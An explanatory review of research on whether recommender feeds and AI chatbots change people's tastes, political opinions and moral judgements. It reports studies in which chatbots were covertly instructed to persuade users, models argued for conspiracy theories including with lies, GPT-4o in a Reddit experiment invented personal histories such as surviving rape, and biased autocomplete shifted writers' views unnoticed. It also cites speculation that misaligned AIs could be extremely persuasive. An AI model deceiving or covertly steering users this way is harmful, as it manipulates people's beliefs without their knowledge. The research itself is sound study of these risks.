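The largest study, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), followed 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, they saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. Some saw podcasts that a model had chosen based on their musical tastes, while the rest saw podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country. The personalised shelf increased podcast streams by 28.9 per cent. Among people who streamed any podcasts, those with the personalised shelf also listened to a narrower range of categories.

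Holtz and colleagues then followed both groups for eleven weeks. The differences shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, both for podcasts on the home screen and for those people found elsewhere in the app. The researchers concluded that a short period of personalised recommendations had not changed what people sought out for themselves.

That is the best evidence against a lasting effect, but it has two gaps. Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, so both groups had it for much of the follow-up. Both groups had also seen podcasts during the experiment. If the shelf gave both of them a lasting taste for podcasts in general, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

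Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, measured taste more directly. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little electronic music. After four weeks without intervention, the participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. Half heard twenty electronic genres and half heard only trance. A month after the mixes stopped, the participants answered the same questionnaire again.

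The participants' openness to electronic music, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose slightly by the end of the listening period. A month later, the difference from the start was no longer statistically significant. The participants reported a bigger change in a final survey, where they rated their past and present appreciation of the music on a five-point scale. The average was 3.07 for before the study and 3.67 for after it. They may have misremembered how they used to feel, or wanted to give the researchers a good result. Every group in the study heard music, so even the small rise in openness could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

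People who heard the varied mixes tended to rate them lower than the trance group rated theirs, but they opened the accompanying playlists more often, sometimes after mixes they had disliked. A recommender would therefore have favoured variety if it were scored on playlist visits, but trance if it were scored on ratings.

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, found that participants' ordinary listening, as shown by the top tracks on their Spotify profiles, moved somewhat closer over six weeks to a genre they were exploring with a special tool. But the participants had chosen the genre themselves, which is very different from drifting toward whatever a feed recommends.

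Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can influence who we are as well as what we do. The experiments on taste neither establish this nor rule it out. They lasted weeks, and a small effect that accumulates over years of feed use would be very hard to detect in that time.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The evidence on political attitudes is better. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. Users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed with the newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay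 on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test both switching the algorithm on for some people and switching it off for others. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

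| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

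All the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are statistically significant except the zero in the last row, and none of the effects of switching it off are. In raw figures, 25.2 per cent of those who moved to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common among those who moved.

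The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to shift in seven weeks.

The shift in opinion matches what the algorithm showed people. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5) and fewer by news organisations (11.3 per cent, compared with 26.7). Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing their views, but the sample was too small to be sure of this.

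The survey could not separate a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. Ranking immigration or crime above other issues is a preference about what government should do, but someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher because they now think there is more of it. The study also gives no reason to think that X's system showed these posts because changing opinions improved its score. The posts it favoured got far more likes and comments, which is enough to explain why an engagement-driven feed would choose them.

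### Why switching off changed so little

The effect of switching off X's algorithm is consistent with earlier research on Facebook and Instagram. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to move consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments with Meta that removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources had no effect on attitudes either.

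If a feed algorithm had already changed people's political views, and the change lasted, switching it off would have no effect. So these results don't show that feed algorithms have little political influence, though many people took them as evidence of that.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's suggestions could go on shaping people's feeds after it is switched off, because people keep following the accounts it led them to. People who moved to X's algorithmic feed began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. By the end, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feed shows only followed accounts, so the researchers could check what these users would see if they went back to it. Their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more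 posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left. Users whose algorithm was switched off kept following much the same accounts as before.

This would reconcile the two studies, since the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. It remains an inference, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same users. X users who had chosen the chronological feed were also unusual, in that they were older, better educated, and had actively rejected the default. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The platforms also differ, and X's algorithm favoured one political side in a way that Meta's may not have.

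Changes to their feeds can still affect long-standing users, however. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tried five methods, such as promoting posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, or adding news from reliable sources. Taken together, these methods reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap had been growing by an average of 0.6 points a year for decades. An earlier ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile partisan posts down the feed on X, had narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

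So a feed can change even attitudes that X's own algorithm did not, if someone selects the posts for that purpose. The effects are small, and Stray and colleagues found none on seven of their ten main outcomes, including well-being and news knowledge. They expect larger effects if platforms adopted such methods themselves, since the extension worked only on desktop computers. They measured attitudes while the altered feeds were still running, so it is unknown whether people would stay less hostile after their old feeds returned.

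## How persuasive AI is in experiments and in ordinary use

A chatbot can reply when a person disagrees and resume the argument the next evening, whereas a feed only selects what she sees next. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that such two-way, prolonged exchanges make persuasion by AI a new kind of risk.

Most experiments on AI persuasion use a chatbot that researchers have told to persuade. They therefore test how well AI can change people's minds when told to, not whether its training gives it an incentive to do so.

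### The case for expecting superpersuasion

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes suggested that persuasive AI could do harm even if developers solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) in a narrow sense. People might still lack the philosophical competence to limit its effects. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) set out an early academic version of this worry.

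Much of their argument is about stamina and scale. A politician may have a few speechwriters, but a program can draft many replies to each remark, send the one it predicts will work best, and never get tired or impatient. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see him every few months, while an AI system could check in as often as works best and adjust its message based on what had worked on other people. It could also hold personal conversations with millions of people at once, far more than a campaign's volunteers could manage. A language model can also draw on more facts about almost any subject than one person could remember.

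An AI's relationship with the user could matter most to how persuasive it is. Burtell and Woodside imagine someone who watches a political debate and then messages their virtual romantic partner. The chatbot asks what they thought of it and steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. It knows this person well, and they trust it. Burtell and Woodside fear that people might come to adopt the beliefs of the machines, or of the few people who run them. But they also suggest that AI may be less persuasive because a chatbot has no body language and has never eaten at the restaurant it recommends, and because people often distrust new technology.

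Some heads of AI companies share the worry. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that many people would fall to extremely persuasive AI and that he might be one of them. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, imagines an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, rather than a hypnosis machine.

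### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people directly. They ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting the data) with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or one of several leading AI models, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

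To find people who could win, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn a £1,000 prize. The third group was professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

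| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters came back for coaching and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

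The fourth experiment compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

AI beat some of the best human persuaders the researchers could find, at least in typed conversations between strangers. It shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. That is a large advantage, but it may not amount to superpersuasion, since about half of the initial opponents still did not support the proposal.

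Much of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than the others.

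### More facts in less time

The AI wrote 294 words per message and sent each one in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short as a debater's and send them as slowly, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The researchers think the restriction mattered because it left the AI less room for facts. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well their partner understood them. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved.

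This is good evidence that volume matters, though the experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, so even with coaching they made fewer than five per conversation. Yet they did as well as the restricted AI did with twelve, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive on average.

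Given this result, the parts of the superpersuasion argument about speed and breadth of information have support, but the part about knowledge of the individual has much less. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes an earlier study with more than 42,000 British participants, in which tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. But an AI could learn much more about someone from months of private conversation than from a few facts about their age and politics.

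### Whether the claims have to be true

Even if facts are what persuade people, accurate claims may not have an advantage over false ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were wrong.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this more directly. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. The researchers allowed the AI to lie, and in the first experiment they used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, the rise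 was 11.9 points and the fall was 12.9. The rise and the fall did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount with either version.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories still worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but promoting them now raised belief by only 4.6. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. When it did comply, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Requiring every statement to be true therefore removes much of the danger, but not all of it, even when only beliefs are at stake.

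Results also varied by model in a fourth experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracy theories effectively when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, and people who talked to it ended up believing the theories less.

Corrections also worked. After a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they were corrected immediately and told that the first AI had misled them, and someone deceived in ordinary life would rarely get either the prompt correction or the admission.

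### Why people argue back less

People may also resist AI less than they resist each other. Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes studies he ran with a colleague in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

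Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade a machine. Many participants said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. If he is right, telling users that they are talking to AI may not protect them, and could even make them easier to persuade. His topics are closer to everyday life than most in this research. However, a person who switches to morning exercise may only have changed their mind about which time of day is healthier.

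### Getting people to listen

All these participants had agreed to have the conversation, usually for money. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is cheaper by this estimate, but not dramatically so. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and online information, similarly forecasts that most people will go on reading little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

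Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that but lost badly, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that sent chatbot messages to voters got replies from 1.7 per cent of them. Between a tenth and a fifth of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. OpenAI's first report on foreign governments' attempts to use ChatGPT for propaganda covered five operations, none of which reached a real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

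The election results are the weakest part of this case. Advertisements differ from conversations, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point swing caused by AI. OpenAI could also report only on the operations it had detected. The text messages are better evidence because they show what happens when a chatbot approaches strangers who have no reason to talk to it.

But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a chatbot company already has their attention. It could instruct its chatbot to favour one side without telling users.

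### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that possibility. The researchers built a chatbot service similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters in three American states. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

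The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifting 1 per cent and 21 per cent of people, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it connects to jobs, money and the effects of AI, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

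The rarity of hidden arguments explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive at least one was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as people whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. That fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades through the volume of information it provides. A chatbot can't give dozens of facts about basic income to someone who asked for help with a budget without revealing that it is trying to persuade them.

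Timing also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while most of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the last day before the survey, hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. Those people may differ from the rest in ways that affect this comparison, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that effects fade.

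These users were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to call their chatbot biased or say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't use it less during the study, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

### What the experiment leaves open

The sceptics seem to be right about present systems' influence on political opinions. A company that wants to change many people's views through a chatbot has to argue openly, and most users will not choose to stay in a conversation like that. Velez and colleagues add that their own instructions were deliberately restrained, and that a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. They also expect smaller effects on issues where opinions are more settled than they are on basic income.

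It is much less clear that the result carries over to personal preferences. Only 1.8 per cent of conversations on their service concerned economic problems, and 0.3 per cent concerned immigration. But people who talk to a companion chatbot every evening bring up their work, friendships and free time themselves. The violinist would have given a chatbot an opening to discuss practice on most nights of the year, and encouragement to try something new would hardly have looked like propaganda. The study also tested only arguments against what users already thought, so it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot agrees with a passing inclination and strengthens it. Training on users' approval is more likely to produce that behaviour. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years some people may spend with the same assistant.

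The best reply to the sceptics is that experiments may understate what models can do, partly because researchers have to behave ethically. Linch (2026) makes this argument while accepting that AI persuasion has had little visible effect so far. In tests by OpenAI, hired raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the same model argue with real users of a Reddit forum, it seems to have reached the 98th percentile at changing minds, sometimes by inventing a personal history, such as having survived rape. The two studies used different measures, so the comparison is loose, but someone who wanted to manipulate people would also ignore a university's ethics rules.

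Linch also counts building relationships and shaping preferences as persuasion, and fears that AI could entrench preferences people would not have reached through better reflection. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about future systems with goals of their own, adds that such an AI could influence a person's allies and nearly everything he reads. He could hardly avoid it, so it would not have to win his attention. Tadepalli's evidence doesn't count against this possibility, because he expressly leaves out AIs that control a platform, but nothing in the experiments shows that it is about to happen.

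### Changing an opinion without changing a preference

Suppose a man opposes basic income because he thinks people would stop working. A chatbot tells him about trials in which few people stopped, and he comes to support the policy. Like the woman who turned down a job when she learned it paid badly, he has changed a belief but still wants what he wanted before.

Most of the persuasion in these experiments was probably of this kind, since it worked by supplying facts and participants said they had learned from it. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that most persuasion anywhere consists of showing people that something serves interests they already have. He thinks AI could become superhuman at this alone, by finding actions that benefit both the user and whoever runs the system. If so, even superhuman persuasion would not require changing anyone's preferences.

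Opinions can also move this way for good reasons. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers give a group of citizens balanced information and time to discuss a policy, then record how their views have changed. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose judging AI's influence against these changes, because the size of the influence alone does not show whether it is beneficial. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policies with six leading models and found that the models' influence was substantial.

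As with the job offer, a second question could show whether the man's preferences had changed: would he want basic income if people were certain to keep working? Ratings of agreement with a policy do not include such a question. One of Velez and colleagues' three questions comes closer to measuring a value, because it is about whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. But people's answers may also depend on what they think the guarantee would cost.

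An opinion is not even a reliable guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion on nearly 15,000 people, measuring its effects on attitudes and on actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The AI had sizable effects on these actions, but the researchers found no evidence that they were correlated with its effects on attitudes. A change in behaviour doesn't necessarily show a change in what people want, either. In the Save the Children experiment, the AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, so people may have given more because they thought their money would do more good, not because they had come to care more about children. Likewise, a chatbot that barely shifts someone's view of basic income might still affect how much she cares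 about money, music or her friends.

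## Whether talking to a chatbot changes people's values

Psychologists have questionnaires for measuring people's value priorities, such as how much someone cares about money compared with her friends. Researchers who study chatbots have more often asked people to judge particular moral cases or public issues. Those judgements can change while a person's values stay the same, so a study with "values" in its title may not have measured people's values.

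### How psychologists measure values

One of the best-established values questionnaires comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Its current version has 57 short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks it important to be successful. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The portraits cover nineteen values, which fall into four groups. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) explains that people who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours on the circle, while values on opposite sides conflict.

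| Group | Main concerns | Opposed group | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences, pleasure | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for others, equality, nature | Self-enhancement | Social |

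Some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their score for each group of values. This makes the scores relative. If a woman becomes more ambitious but cares about her friends as much as ever, her score for self-transcendence still falls slightly, because her average has risen.

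Rahman and colleagues combine the four scores into a single measure:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each multiplier is the number of portraits for that group in the study's shortened forms. A score of zero means that a person gives equal weight to personal and social values. If the woman rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and changes nothing else, her personal focus rises by 3/7, or 0.43.

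A chatbot can change how someone rates a moral case without changing their values. Suppose a man hears that a manager promoted a relative who was bad at her job, and he rates this 8 out of 9 for immorality. After talking to a chatbot, he rates it 6. He may have come to care less about fairness. If so, he should also become more tolerant of biased judges and referees. Or he may care about fairness as much as before, but the chatbot has persuaded him that the manager was probably under pressure from his family. To find out, we would have to ask him about cases he never discussed with the chatbot.

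Even a change in people's questionnaire answers may not last. Their broad priorities usually shift over years, but the values they are thinking about most vary with what they are doing.

### Five-minute conversations about moral cases

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated the immorality of eight short cases, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. For four of the cases, the chatbot discussed the case and secretly tried to shift the rating. For the other four, it made small talk, for example about cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the cases once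 more.

The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. The table gives the average ratings of the participants who returned. Only 26 of them had any case on which the chatbot argued for strictness.

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
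|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot made small talk | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings would move somewhat in both directions even without a chatbot, which could explain some of the apparent persuasion in these figures. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next. An unusually high rating is partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be lower, and unusually low ratings tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The chatbot nearly always pushed in the direction that ratings would have drifted anyway. The small-talk average doesn't show this drift because it combines high ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise.

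The paper's overall index of persuasion has the same weakness. For the discussed cases, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, and that direction is almost always towards the middle of the scale. For the small-talk cases, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift towards the middle largely cancels out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by separating the small-talk cases first rated above 5 from those first rated below it. Straight after the conversations, ratings had not changed significantly in either group, while ratings of the discussed cases had moved in the intended directions. The immediate effect therefore seems to be real, but the chatbot's arguments may not explain all of it. Thinking about a case for five minutes could moderate an extreme judgement even if the chatbot took no side.

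The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings fell significantly for the small-talk cases first rated above 5, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings did not change significantly for the cases that the chatbot had pushed towards leniency, and they take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if one set of ratings stays the same while the other falls towards it, the difference between them is shrinking. The right comparison is how far each set had moved since the first rating, which the researchers do not report.

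The later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones, whichever way the chatbot had argued, although the paper also describes the effect as strengthening over the two weeks. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell by a further 0.17 points, the same drop as in the small-talk cases.

Participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, though they didn't ask participants this directly. Someone may notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it, and it is hard to know what people mean when they rate a conversation about cats as "convincing". A sample of 53 could also miss a modest difference in ratings.

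It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. When arguing for leniency, the chatbot was supposed to bring up possible motives, pressures and remedies, which could change people's assumptions about the case rather than their values. Its effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved was small and inconsistent. Teng and colleagues suggest that this was because its instructions mentioned only immorality, but someone who had really become less concerned about an offence would probably also want to punish it less.

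### Chatbots that argue from a moral theory

Researchers can remove the main flaw in that design by choosing the direction of persuasion at random. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, using two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that people must follow certain moral rules whatever the consequences. The other argued from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act produces the most well-being overall.

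In the first experiment, 124 people judged whether a harmful act was appropriate in each of twenty dilemmas. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all twenty again on their own.

Counting how often people accept harm would not be enough, because they may accept it out of concern for the greater good or out of indifference to the victim. The researchers therefore used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas the harm does more good than bad, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it does not, so both theories condemn it. If a person rejects the harmful act in a share A of the dilemmas where the theories agree and a share C of those where they conflict, then

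utilitarian inclination U = A − C

deontological inclination D = C / (1 − U)

U measures how much the benefits sway the person. D measures how often they reject harm when the benefits don't decide their answer. Someone who rejects 90 per cent of harmful acts when the theories agree and 40 per cent when they conflict has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8.

The table gives the inclination each chatbot argued for, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

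| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian inclination, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Neither chatbot significantly changed the other inclination. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large, and regression to the mean can't explain them because it would have affected both groups alike.

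Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the principles, but the participants were answering the same twenty dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot. Someone who remembered even some of the answers they had settled on for those dilemmas would produce the same result without having adopted a principle that applies to other cases.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing whether values changed, because it included questions that the chatbots had not discussed. It had 274 American participants, a third of whom judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, users of the deontological chatbot were 0.77 standard deviations higher in deontological inclination, and users of the utilitarian one were 0.67 higher in utilitarian inclination. Everyone then rated eleven proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation and the death penalty.

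Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclinations, which in turn lowered their willingness to vote for each of the eleven policies by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind. They explain the reductions by arguing that people who think in terms of rules would rather keep an existing policy than risk endorsing something wrong.

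This estimate depends on a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not randomly assign an inclination, so something else may link the inclination to the policy ratings. The policies included both abortion rights and the torture of terrorists, and both gun restrictions and the death penalty, so people may simply have been readier to say no after twenty discussions with a chatbot that objected to causing harm. People also rated the policies in the same session, so the experiment does not show whether the effect on new questions lasted.

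### Opinions that people pick up while writing

People in these experiments knew they were discussing a moral question with a chatbot, but a writing assistant can influence someone who thinks she is only setting down her own views. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

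Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people, described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone. The suggestions also changed opinions more than a list of the same arguments shown before writing.

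About 30 per cent of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and the researchers found a shift among them too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because these people selected themselves by ignoring the suggestions and may have differed from the control group in other ways.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks beforehand, so they could measure how much each person changed. People who had the assistant again moved towards its position, while people without it did not move.

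The autocomplete research is better evidence about awareness than the likeability ratings from Hong Kong. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most denied it had influenced their thinking. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their views. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Correction did work in the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, but there an AI rebutted the particular claims. A general warning leaves the arguments unanswered, and in this case people had also written an essay in favour of them.

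A related study may explain why writers feel in control. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when writers paused, typically for two seconds, often before they had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged the suggestion and built on it instead of searching for an idea of their own. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. But their essays were more likely to include topics the assistant had raised, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly.

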